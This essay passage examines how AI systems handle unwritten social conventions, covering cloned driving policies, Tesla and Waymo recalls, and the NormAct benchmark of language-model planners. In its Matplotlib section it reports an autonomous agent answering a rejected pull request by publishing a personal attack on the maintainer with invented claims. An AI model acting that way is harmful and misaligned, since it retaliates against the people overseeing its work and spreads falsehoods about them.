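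Recordings of drivers who waved may not include the wave. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's clone received the road layout and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, which do not capture hand gestures. In data like these, a driver who was waved through looks the same as one who went without a signal. More hours of recordings in this format would add examples of the movement without recording the signal.

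Developers can search for rare events instead of waiting for them to turn up. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses a neural network that learns to imitate people's driving from camera video. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, describes training clips of critical situations that most drivers may never meet.

It is harder to tell whether such clips have taught the system rare conventions. Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. The results cover 73,230 tests at intersections and 199 on "living streets", where pedestrians have priority, but have no separate category for funeral processions, roadworks or hand signals. The car passed a test if the safety driver did not need to intervene to keep it safe and legal, so it could pass even if it ignored a wave and left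 everyone waiting.

### Data from places with different conventions

Large datasets usually combine recordings from many places. Suppose 70% of the recorded encounters on narrow roads come from a town where everyone passes on the right, and the other 30% from a town where everyone passes on the left. Nothing in the recordings identifies the town.

Let *q* be the probability with which the clone passes on the right. The usual training method gives it an average penalty of −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. A clone that passed on the right 99% of the time would be a much better driver in the first town, but its penalty would be 1.39.

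The perfectly fitted clone passes on the wrong side in 30% of its meetings in the first town, although everyone there passes on the right. With the payoffs from the two-driver game, it averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3 per meeting. In the second town, it is wrong 70% of the time. If the developer made it always take the more likely action, it would make no errors in the first town but would be wrong at every meeting in the second.

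Each recorded driver kept to one side, unlike this clone. More data in the same proportions would only bring *q* closer to 0.7. The clone needs an input that distinguishes the towns, such as its location, the road markings or the side other cars are driving on.

Real roads offer many such clues about which side to drive on. Tesla's staff drove almost two million miles in Europe to collect training data, including 182,600 miles in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left, and 159,764 in France, where they drive on the right. Tesla reports no collisions caused by FSD in about a million test miles across Europe, of which 50,001 were in the UK. Safety drivers could intervene, but a system that chose sides at random would still be very unlikely to avoid causing a collision over that distance.

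A clone is more likely to mix up conventions that are less visible. A junction in Pittsburgh can look much like one in Cleveland, so a clone trained on both cities might wait for the turning car only some of the time. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge a related limit to their finding that half an hour of human data greatly improved self-play. The Waymo recordings they used may be so homogeneous that a small sample represents them well, and a more varied set of drivers might require more data.

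### Habits that the law forbids

A clone can also break the law by copying people accurately. The official record of Tesla's 2022 recall of cars that rolled through stop signs describes a programmed function, although the recall is the usual example of such copying. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers 53,822 cars with a test version of the software called FSD Beta. From October 2020, the software let cars go through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping.

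The report states that the function "is designed to allow" this under seven conditions. The driver had to have enabled it in the settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour. No relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists could be nearby. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition was not met, the car would stop completely.

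The rolling-stop function had a setting and a list of fixed thresholds, which suggest that engineers wrote it as a rule, and the report does not mention learning from drivers. The engineers may well have had the "California stop" in mind. NHTSA warned that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function. The company met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable rolling stops with a software update.

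A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD Beta could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs", including in how long it stopped at some stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) leaves the cause blank, so it does not show that the cars learned this from people either.

Better evidence of a learned rolling stop comes from August 2023, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD. Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of explicit code, while version 12 learned from videos of human driving and had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). At one junction, the car slowed down and rolled over the stop line.

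Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said during the drive that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. At that rate, a perfectly fitted clone would stop at one sign in 200. More data would not fix this, because it would make the clone match the human rate more closely. According to Musk, Tesla specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

Stop signs remained among the weaker categories in Tesla's 2025 European tests. FSD passed 92.9% of 2,707 stop-sign tests, compared with 99.2% at intersections generally. The safety driver may have intervened for reasons other than a rolling stop, so the pass rate doesn't measure how much of that human habit remained.

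Speeding is a harder case because matching the speed of traffic helps drivers coordinate. Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the speed limit when the surrounding traffic did. Tesla analysed 680 samples of FSD speeding and found that the car was at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of them. The car may not have learned this habit, since engineers can also program a car to follow the speed of traffic.

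Claims Journal (2026) reported in June that Finland and Norway had raised concerns about Tesla's FSD. An Estonian official was also concerned about speeding, although Estonia had approved the system because the driver remains responsible. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November the Dutch vehicle authority approved a change that reduced how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, the car can now go no faster than 55, even if everyone around it is driving at 65. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

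## Language-model agents that know a convention but do not act on it

Language models learn from text that includes etiquette guides, local news, forum arguments and complaints about other drivers. A current model can probably give a fair description of the Pittsburgh left if asked. A driving policy trained by self-play has no such text to learn from, and a cloned driver has only the recorded movements. So when an agent built on a language model breaks a convention, ignorance is often not the cause, although it can be, because written accounts of a convention tend to leave out its finer conditions.

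Suppose someone tells an agent to collect a parcel from a counter where several people are queueing. If asked, the agent could explain that people should wait their turn, but it might still plan a route to the counter without treating the people as a queue. Or it might identify the queue and go to the front anyway, because it was told to get the parcel. Recognising a norm when asked, noticing that it applies now and changing the plan to follow it are separate abilities, so a test result for one is weak evidence about the others.

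### Recognising a norm when asked

Language models do well when a question points them to the norm. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories about knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in line, being on time and offering a seat to an elderly person. A character followed the norm in some stories and broke it in others. Bystanders praised, advised or scolded the character, or did nothing. The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

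The two best models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, both old by now, gave the same answers as people more than 96% of the time. The models did worse when they saw the stories as four-panel comic strips, and all of them had trouble with more complicated norms. In one of the hardest types of story, a bystander scolds people for failing to scold the offender.

The test makes the norm easy to identify. The question "What is the norm?" implies that there is one, and a hundred-word story about someone dropping litter contains little else to consider. The stories may also be unusually clear because GPT-4o wrote them. An agent collecting a parcel is not asked what the norm is, and most of what it sees has nothing to do with queueing.

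### Acting when nobody mentions the norm

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested what models do without that hint. They built 550 scenes in a simulator, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. In every scene, the agent could reach its goal either by following a norm or by breaking it. For example, an agent told to go to a bin across the road could use the crosswalk or walk straight over. The researchers checked that each scene could be completed without breaking the norm.

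GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as planners. Each planner received the goal, a first-person picture of the scene, a second picture with the objects numbered, and a list of possible actions, such as moving to an object, picking something up, speaking to someone and waiting. The planner wrote a sequence of actions, the simulator carried it out, and the planner could then continue for up to two more rounds.

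The researchers scored only the planners' actions. A planner failed if it took someone's belongings, even if it had first written about the importance of politeness. It also failed if it broke the norm on the way, even if it ended up in the right place.

Each planner attempted every scene under three conditions that differed only in the instruction. With no cue, the instruction contained only the goal. A category cue added a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules." A specific cue stated the rule itself, such as using the crosswalk.

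With no cue, the planners reached 67.4% of the goals and followed 24.7% of the norms. They did both in 20.3% of trials, or about three in ten of the trials in which they reached the goal. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was to reach the goal and break the norm. Compliance rose to 43.9% with the category cue and to 63.8% with the rule stated. The share of trials in which the planners did both rose to 34.5% and 50.6%, respectively.

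The average conceals large differences between tasks. The figures below are the percentages of trials in which the planners followed the norm.

| Task | No cue | Category cue | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding interruption | 68.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Respecting belongings | 56.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Giving way | 38.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 |
| Crossing the road | 37.3 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Approaching before talking | 33.3 | 31.3 | 74.7 |
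| Turning off taps | 21.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3 | 35.3 | 32.0 |
| Giving priority to an elder | 7.3 | 32.0 | 49.3 |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7 | 16.7 | 71.3 |
| Washing the bowl after eating | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Putting shared objects back | 0.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |

Not all of these norms are conventions in Lewis's sense. Queueing solves a coordination problem, but washing a bowl mostly doesn't.

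Two of the norms, queueing and seats for the elderly, also appear in Chowdhury and colleagues' stories. Older models identified these rules almost perfectly in text, yet newer models acted on them in fewer than one in ten NormAct trials. The models and formats differ too much for an exact comparison. NormAct itself provides better evidence, because it tested the same planners in the same scenes with and without prompting. They almost never stayed out of a private bedroom unprompted but did so 71.3% of the time when prompted, so they were capable of the behaviour.

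In both tasks with no compliance, the norm requires another step after the goal has been reached. The agent has to wash the bowl after eating the bread, or put the mop back after mopping the floor. A planner that treats the job as finished once it reaches the goal skips that step. These failures are also the most debatable, since plenty of people eat first and wash up later. The agent couldn't do that, because the trial ended when the planner judged the task complete.

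### When stating the rule is not enough

The planners broke the rule in more than a third of trials even when the instruction stated it. Stating the rule made almost no difference to road crossing, and it helped with queueing slightly less than the category cue did. In both tasks, the agent has to go to a particular place (the crosswalk or the end of the line) before its destination. The planners may have taken the rule into account but failed to turn it into a route, especially as one of the available actions simply moves the agent to an object.

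Sometimes a planner followed the norm but failed to achieve its goal. In the interruption task, the agent is lost and has to ask for directions. Two people are talking and a third is free, so a human would ask the third. Stating the rule against interrupting raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the agent both complied and achieved its goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With the rule stated, the agent interrupted nobody but failed at its task in half of all trials.

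Zhao and colleagues used another language model to assign a main cause to each failure. Failure to identify the norm was the main cause in 47.3% of all trials with no cue, 32.8% with the category cue and 12.5% with the rule stated. The share of trials in which the planner sacrificed the goal to the norm, or the norm to the goal, rose from 6.8% to 18.0% and then 21.9%. These labels are rough. One of the researchers checked 120 of them with the model's answers visible and agreed with 97. But the overall trend fits the scores. As the planners got more help noticing the norm, a larger share of the remaining failures came from difficulty combining it with the task.

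### What kind of information helps

To test whether the planners lacked knowledge of norms, Zhao and colleagues supplied it through three more kinds of cue, using only Gemini 3 Pro. For the retrieval cue, a program searched NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for particular situations, and gave the planner the five that seemed closest to the scene and task. For the evidence cue, a person described the relevant facts without stating the rule, for instance that several people were standing in an ordered line near the pickup point. For the generated cue, a small model called NormPredictor took the picture and the goal as input and produced a short description with a suggested norm.

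| Cue given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached (%) | Norm followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6 | 24.5 |
| Category | 78.9 | 43.5 |
| Generated by NormPredictor | 74.2 | 50.2 |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Rule stated | 74.9 | 70.4 |

The retrieved norms raised compliance by only 2.9 percentage points, while the description of the facts raised it by 45.5 points, nearly as much as stating the rule. Given the description, Gemini 3 Pro evidently supplied the missing rule itself in many scenes. This is the strongest evidence that the planner had the knowledge but failed to connect it to the scene.

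The retrieval result is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody checked whether the five norms were relevant. If the search returned restaurant advice for a scene at a parcel counter, the planner had nothing useful to apply. General rules can help when they are the right ones, as the specific cue for the mop was a general rule that people should return used items to their original places. The planner seems to have needed someone to pick that rule out of the thousands that might apply.

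The evidence cue also did some of this selection, because a person who already knew the norm chose which facts to include. Mentioning a zebra crossing in an instruction encourages the planner to use it. Some descriptions hinted at the norm more directly. The private-room description included an instruction to consider whether to enter, and the mop description stated that the tool would be out of place after use. The 67.1% therefore overstates what a neutral description would achieve.

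A written description also makes up for poor vision. Chowdhury and colleagues' models were worse at norms in pictures than in text, and a planner might fail to join a queue because it did not make out the queue. The experiment can't fully separate this from a planner that sees the people but doesn't treat them as relevant. The category cue helps separate the two because it doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance without describing anything in the scene or stating an exact rule. The planner must therefore already have had enough information to comply in those extra cases.

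NormPredictor named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, which shows that a model can sometimes recognize which norm applies. When the researchers hid the picture from NormPredictor but not from Gemini 3 Pro, compliance fell from 50.2% to 36.7%, and the share of goals reached fell from 74.2% to 31.6%. NormPredictor was therefore using the picture as well as the goal. However, its training images covered the same eleven tasks as the test, although the scenes were new. It had to choose among a handful of familiar norms, which is much easier than working out which custom applies in an unfamiliar workplace.

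Zhao and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their benchmark. The scenes are synthetic and short, the planners choose from ready-made actions, and relationships do not develop over time. The norms do not hold in every culture, and some overlap with formal rules. A language model scored part of four tasks, though it agreed with a human checker on 238 of 240 samples. Each planner attempted each scene only once per condition, so small differences between individual tasks may be due to chance.

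### An agent in an open-source project

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts that volunteers maintain. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Willison (2026) notes that the pull request responded to an issue labeled "Good first issue".

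The proposed change replaced a slow array operation with a faster one in three places. According to the agent's own log, published as Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the change cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the pull request, commenting that "this issue is intended for human contributors".

Maintainers could often fix a good first issue themselves, but they leave it open so that a newcomer can learn how the project works and perhaps stay. An agent that fixes the issue takes away that opportunity, however good its code is. An older version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* recommended these issues to newcomers without reserving them for humans, although it did require people who used AI to understand their changes. By June 2026, Matplotlib had put the custom in writing. Because the issues are meant to bring in newcomers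 who might keep contributing, maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests on them. The guide now also bars agents from interacting directly with the project.

The agent may have broken a written policy as well as a custom. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the project already required a human to be able to show that they understood any new code. He describes closing the pull request as routine.

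The agent then searched Shambaugh's record and found that he had made similar changes himself, including one with a 25% speed-up. It published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. Shambaugh says the post also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet. He replied on the pull request that someone who disagrees with a decision should first ask for an explanation, and that a public accusation of prejudice was inappropriate whether or not a written policy forbade it. The agent later apologised.

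In a follow-up post, Shambaugh published a statement from an anonymous person who claimed to have set up the agent. This operator had told it to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it, "you should act more professional".

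The operator also supplied the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, call things out and not let people intimidate it. One line read "Don't stand down." The file also included a rule, labeled the only real one, that began "Don't be an asshole."

If the file is genuine, the agent had an instruction that covered the situation. "Don't be an asshole" resembles NormAct's category cue, because it tells the agent to be decent but leaves it to work out what that requires when a volunteer closes a pull request. The file also had several lines that encouraged a fight, which conflicted with this broad rule. Shambaugh thinks the file was primed for drama, but he notes that it is tame compared with the elaborate prompts people normally use to make models misbehave.

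The agent did act on some norms. Its post appealed to the principle that maintainers should judge code on its merits, which many programmers would accept, and it used public criticism, which people do use to punish those who break norms. Its mistake was partly that it chose norms that didn't fit the situation. It applied the principle to an issue intended to teach someone, and answered an ordinary refusal with a personal attack. The internet contains plenty of posts like this one, so a model trained on it has learned how people denounce each other as well as how they settle disagreements. Shambaugh's closing comment was also very short, and the agent supplied the reason itself.

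In its apology, the agent wrote that the right response to a decision that seems wrong is to ask for clarification. Shambaugh had already explained this custom to it by then, so the apology doesn't establish that the agent would have given the same answer an hour before the attack, although a current language model very likely would.

Nobody has confirmed the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote it. He bases the first figure partly on the speed of the work and on a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity that included the attack and the apology. The operator said the agent switched between models from several companies, so the incident can't be attributed to a particular model.

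### Conventions among language models

Language models can also form conventions with each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this in large groups of agents in 2025. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' summary, the groups developed shared naming conventions that no one had imposed, social biases could arise in the same way, and a minority could change the prevailing convention.

The result suggests that agents dealing mostly with one another could settle on practices that people don't share, as the simulated drivers did with sides of the road, and that such practices need not be permanent.

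In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (September 2026) criticised much research on groups of language models for treating matching behaviour as a norm. Agents may behave alike because they imitate each other, because it benefits them, or because they share a view of what is acceptable. These groups look the same until conditions change. Agents that behave well only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does.

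The paper cites the naming study among others, but its objection applies mainly to research on cooperation. A shared name is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, so each agent has reason to keep using it as long as it expects the others to. That expectation is not enough to sustain cooperation when each agent would do better by letting the others make the effort.

Muralidharan and colleagues used a game of this second kind. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, an agent received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four, so an agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it contributed. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 16 points. If one kept everything while the others gave all their points, it ended with 22 and the others with 12 each.

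After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable. The agents saw their own answers again in later rounds. Asking these questions raised the average contribution in all four models tested, by 0.58 to 1.39 points out of 10. The questions may have worked much like NormAct's category cue, by making a model consider a norm that it would otherwise have left out of its decision.

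The answers showed differences that were not visible in the contributions. In groups that discussed their choices, the agents came to agree almost completely on what was typical, but less closely on what was acceptable. Three of the models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, tended to move their next contribution towards the amount they had called acceptable. GPT-4o-mini adjusted towards what it thought was typical, but showed no significant tendency to move towards what it called acceptable, and in a quarter of cases it named no acceptable amount. This suggests that its groups had something closer to a shared habit of matching than to a norm.

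All four are small, older models, and the researchers do not treat the answers as evidence of human-like beliefs. An agent might also report as "typical" whatever it had just seen the others do. But when the researchers disrupted the groups in a further test, the agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their behaviour, so for a time they could again name a standard that they were not yet following.

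## Robotaxis and the informal practice of road traffic

Waymo's driverless taxis make more than half a million trips a week on city streets, according to a company statement in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). On every trip, the car meets people who expect it to drive roughly as a local would. Many of those expectations are about the second or two when two road users work out who goes first.

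### How road users signal to each other

Drivers communicate mostly through how they move their cars. A driver who slows down well before a narrow gap is offering it to the oncoming car, and one who keeps up a steady speed is claiming it. At a junction, a driver who creeps forward is asking to go, and one who pauses for a long time is letting others go first. A car that drifts towards the centre line is probably about to turn left, even if its indicator is off. Drivers add a wave or a flash of the headlights when the movement might be unclear. Pedestrians can show whether they want to cross by stepping off the kerb or standing back from it.

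The same movement can mean different things depending on its timing. At an American four-way stop, the first driver to arrive goes first, but drivers who arrive almost together have to agree on who that was. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction who has filmed self-driving cars in the United States, explains that drivers watch for another car to move or slow slightly and react at once. The self-driving cars stopped for a long time, and when they set off, another car sometimes did too, so they stopped again. The other driver may have taken the long pause as permission to go.

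Turning across traffic also depends on timing. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) describes the area where two cars' paths cross as a conflict zone, which the turning car should leave before the next oncoming car arrives. The time between the two is the safety margin. Suppose a turn takes four seconds. A driver who wants a one-second margin needs a five-second gap, and a driver who wants four seconds needs an eight-second gap. If oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per second, and the driver needs a gap of *τ* seconds, the average wait is

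(e^(*λτ*) − 1 − *λτ*) / *λ*.

With one oncoming car every six seconds on average, the bolder driver waits about 3 seconds and the more cautious one about 9. With one every three seconds, the waits are about 8 and 32 seconds. The same extra caution therefore adds far more delay on a busy road, and it also delays everyone queueing behind the car.

Carmakers knew about the problem early. *Developing Social Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) reported that Nissan aimed to build a car that would fit into the flow of traffic without holding people up or attracting attention.

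### A family at the kerb

Erik Vinkhuyzen later worked with Brown and Mathias Broth on *The Halting Problem*, a 2023 study of how self-driving cars behaved on real roads. Companies keep most of their performance data secret, so the researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed from inside the cars. The cars were Waymos and Teslas, and the analysis focused on yielding, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*.

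The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one exchange from the videos:

1. A family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States. They want to cross, but there is no pedestrian crossing.
2. A self-driving car approaches and slows down. From a human driver, this would look like an offer to let them cross.
3. The two adults decline the offer by waving the car on.
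4. The car stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. The family could reasonably take this as a firmer offer.
5. They accept it and start to cross.
6. The car moves off, and the family jump back onto the pavement.
7. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

Most of the car's actions make sense separately, such as slowing down near pedestrians and stopping in case they step out. Even setting off may have followed from a calculation that the road was clear a moment earlier. In sequence, though, the car stopped as if offering to wait, kept waiting after the wave, and then drove at the people who had accepted the offer. A video can't show whether the software failed to detect the wave, responded to it 11 seconds late or ignored gestures altogether.

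The researchers found similar trouble with yielding elsewhere in the footage. They studied the sequences in depth and did not try to estimate how often such failures occur, which would be difficult because enthusiasts choose what to upload. The cars are also several years out of date, but Brown's more recent observations at four-way stops suggest that the timing problem persists in newer cars.

The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting* describes the cars' tendency to stop in the middle of the road whenever they detect a problem. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reports that a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in an intersection shortly before 9 a.m. and held up traffic until staff moved it. A spokesperson said that the cars stop for safety reasons and that such stops were rare for the distance driven. Hannah Pelikan, who studied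 self-driving shuttle buses with Brown's group, objects that human interaction has no "time-out mode" (Stockholm University). People keep interpreting a car's behavior after it stops, and they may be making room for it to leave.

### More assertive cars

By 2025 many San Franciscans had noticed that Waymos were becoming less timid. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive.

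One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown after hers sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thought they handled traffic at least as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes passed uncomfortably close to other cars. Ludwick gave the similar example of a delivery truck blocking the lane on a road with a double yellow line. Drivers are not supposed to cross the line, but they are not supposed to obstruct traffic either. A person would drive around the truck, and Waymos now do the same.

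Other changes were harder to defend. Bindley describes a Waymo that avoided waiting its turn at a four-way stop with several lanes by accelerating alongside the car next to it, then changed lanes without signalling. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for making a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. A Waymo operator apologised through the car's speaker, and the officers could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. California has since changed its rules to allow citations for driverless cars, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

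Pedestrians had found Waymos assertive even earlier. In December 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried more than 20 times to cross at a San Francisco crosswalk as Waymos approached, putting one foot in the road and waiting. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, the cars stopped about three times in ten, and he couldn't work out why they stopped only some of the time. Waymo said its software looks for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward movement, and considers the speed and distance of other vehicles, so a car might not stop if those in the next lane aren't stopping. Fowler tested only one crosswalk, and his stationary foot may have been an unusually weak signal, but California law as he describes it requires cars to stop anyway.

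### School buses, closed lanes and police

The best-documented failures occur when the usual right to drive on no longer applies. In December 2025 Waymo reported that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from getting in the way of buses. Moving out of a bus's way is usually considerate, so those features may have contributed to the problem, but this is a guess.

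Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 the regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review occurred after the company said it had installed the fix.

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones several times in 2026. In the Phoenix area, they passed signs about closed ramps and entered work zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane. The recall report, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), attributes the errors to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. These clusters illustrate how cars running the same software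 can all make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who enters a closed lane by accident usually does so alone.

The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) records that Waymo began updating the software in mid-June to detect and avoid freeway construction zones. Waymo returned to freeways that summer after a pause. But on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101.

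California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. To lift the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things. Waymo stressed that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance.

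The DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol officers were conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold back all the traffic behind them, often by weaving across the lanes. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes a driver's video of a Waymo trying to pass the patrol cars. Drivers must obey police who are directing traffic, but no sign or painted line shows that the lane beside a patrol car is closed. People infer this from the weaving car and from everyone else staying behind it.

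On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One dealt with closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other dealt with intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Their instructions can override the posted rules (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*), so a car that obeys only lights and signs can't drive legally there. Waymo had finished updating the software for these intersections on 6 November.

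The second recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that the Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped for hand signals, so the car probably treated the instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer. People understand that "stop" still applies when a truck passes between them and the person who gave the signal, though few would think to write that rule down.

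The following table separates breaches of written rules from breaches of tacit conventions. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Event | Written rule broken? | Tacit convention broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitating and restarting at a four-way stop | No | Yes |
| Stopping for the family, then driving at them | Probably, by setting off | Yes |
| Passing a person with a foot in the crosswalk | Yes, on Fowler's account | No, since many drivers do it |
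| Making a forbidden U-turn | Yes | No |
| Going out of turn beside another car | Probably | Yes |
| Crossing a double line to pass a truck | Yes, but another rule favours passing | No, it follows local practice |
| Leaving before a school bus has finished | Yes | No, the duty is a written one |
| Entering a closed freeway lane | Yes | No, signs and cones mark it |
| Trying to pass police in a traffic break | Yes | Yes |
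| Moving off while an officer is out of view | Probably | Yes |

The recalls and the freeway ban all concern cars that broke, or probably broke, a written rule. A car that hesitates at a four-way stop breaks no rule that a regulator could easily cite, so official records probably understate how often robotaxis breach unwritten conventions. However, NHTSA has looked beyond strict violations at least once, since Slashdot mentions an investigation into Waymos driving "in an unexpected and disruptive manner".

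### What is known about the training

Waymo has not published enough to confirm whether the training methods in earlier sections explain these events. A clone that had seen few traffic breaks might well try to pass a patrol car, and a policy rewarded for progress might not wait long enough at a crosswalk. Waymo's researchers have published work on driving networks that learn by imitation and on combining imitation with reinforcement learning, but readers can't tell from a research paper which part of a commercial system caused a particular mistake. A robotaxi's behaviour can also depend on its maps, its perception of the scene, hand-written rules and remote staff.

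The official explanations do not establish whether the cars' behaviour was learned. "Prioritizing" one hazard over another could describe weights that engineers chose or behaviour that a network learned. The school-bus report mentions features that Waymo designed, which could contain rules, learned components or both. Ludwick said that software updates had made the cars more assertive, but engineers can do this by changing a threshold, a reward or the training data.

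Some evidence suggests that a learned policy was not to blame for the Teslas' behaviour in the footage in Brown's study. The study appeared in April 2023, four months before Elon Musk demonstrated the version of Tesla's software that learned from videos of human driving, so engineers had written much of the earlier cars' behaviour by hand. The family's experience at the kerb shows that a car can misread a convention without having learned the wrong one from data. Engineers who write explicit rules may not think to include the meaning of an 11-second stop.

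### When local practice bends the law

People who agree that robotaxis should drive safely disagree about whether they should cross a double yellow line. Suppose a delivery truck has stopped in a narrow street and the driver has gone inside with a parcel. A robotaxi that won't cross the line waits until the driver returns. The cars behind it either wait too or cross the line to pass both vehicles, which keeps them in the oncoming lane longer than passing the truck alone would.

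Following local practice has advantages here, because the drivers behind expect the car to go, and an oncoming driver who sees the truck is probably ready for someone to come around it. The car may not be able to obey every rule, since one forbids crossing the line and another forbids obstructing traffic. Ludwick thinks the car has to make a common-sense trade-off between them. Legal behaviour can also be dangerous when it surprises people. For example, a visitor to Pittsburgh who sets off promptly at a green light may be in danger.

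Advocates of strict legality argue that a robotaxi company that copies local practice puts pedestrians at risk and gives up a chance to improve that practice. Fowler did not want his safety at a crosswalk to depend on Waymo's prediction of whether he would step out, since the law exists to protect him even when drivers guess wrong. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests in the discussion that Slashdot quotes that Waymos could stop conspicuously for people in crosswalks and so encourage human drivers to do the same.

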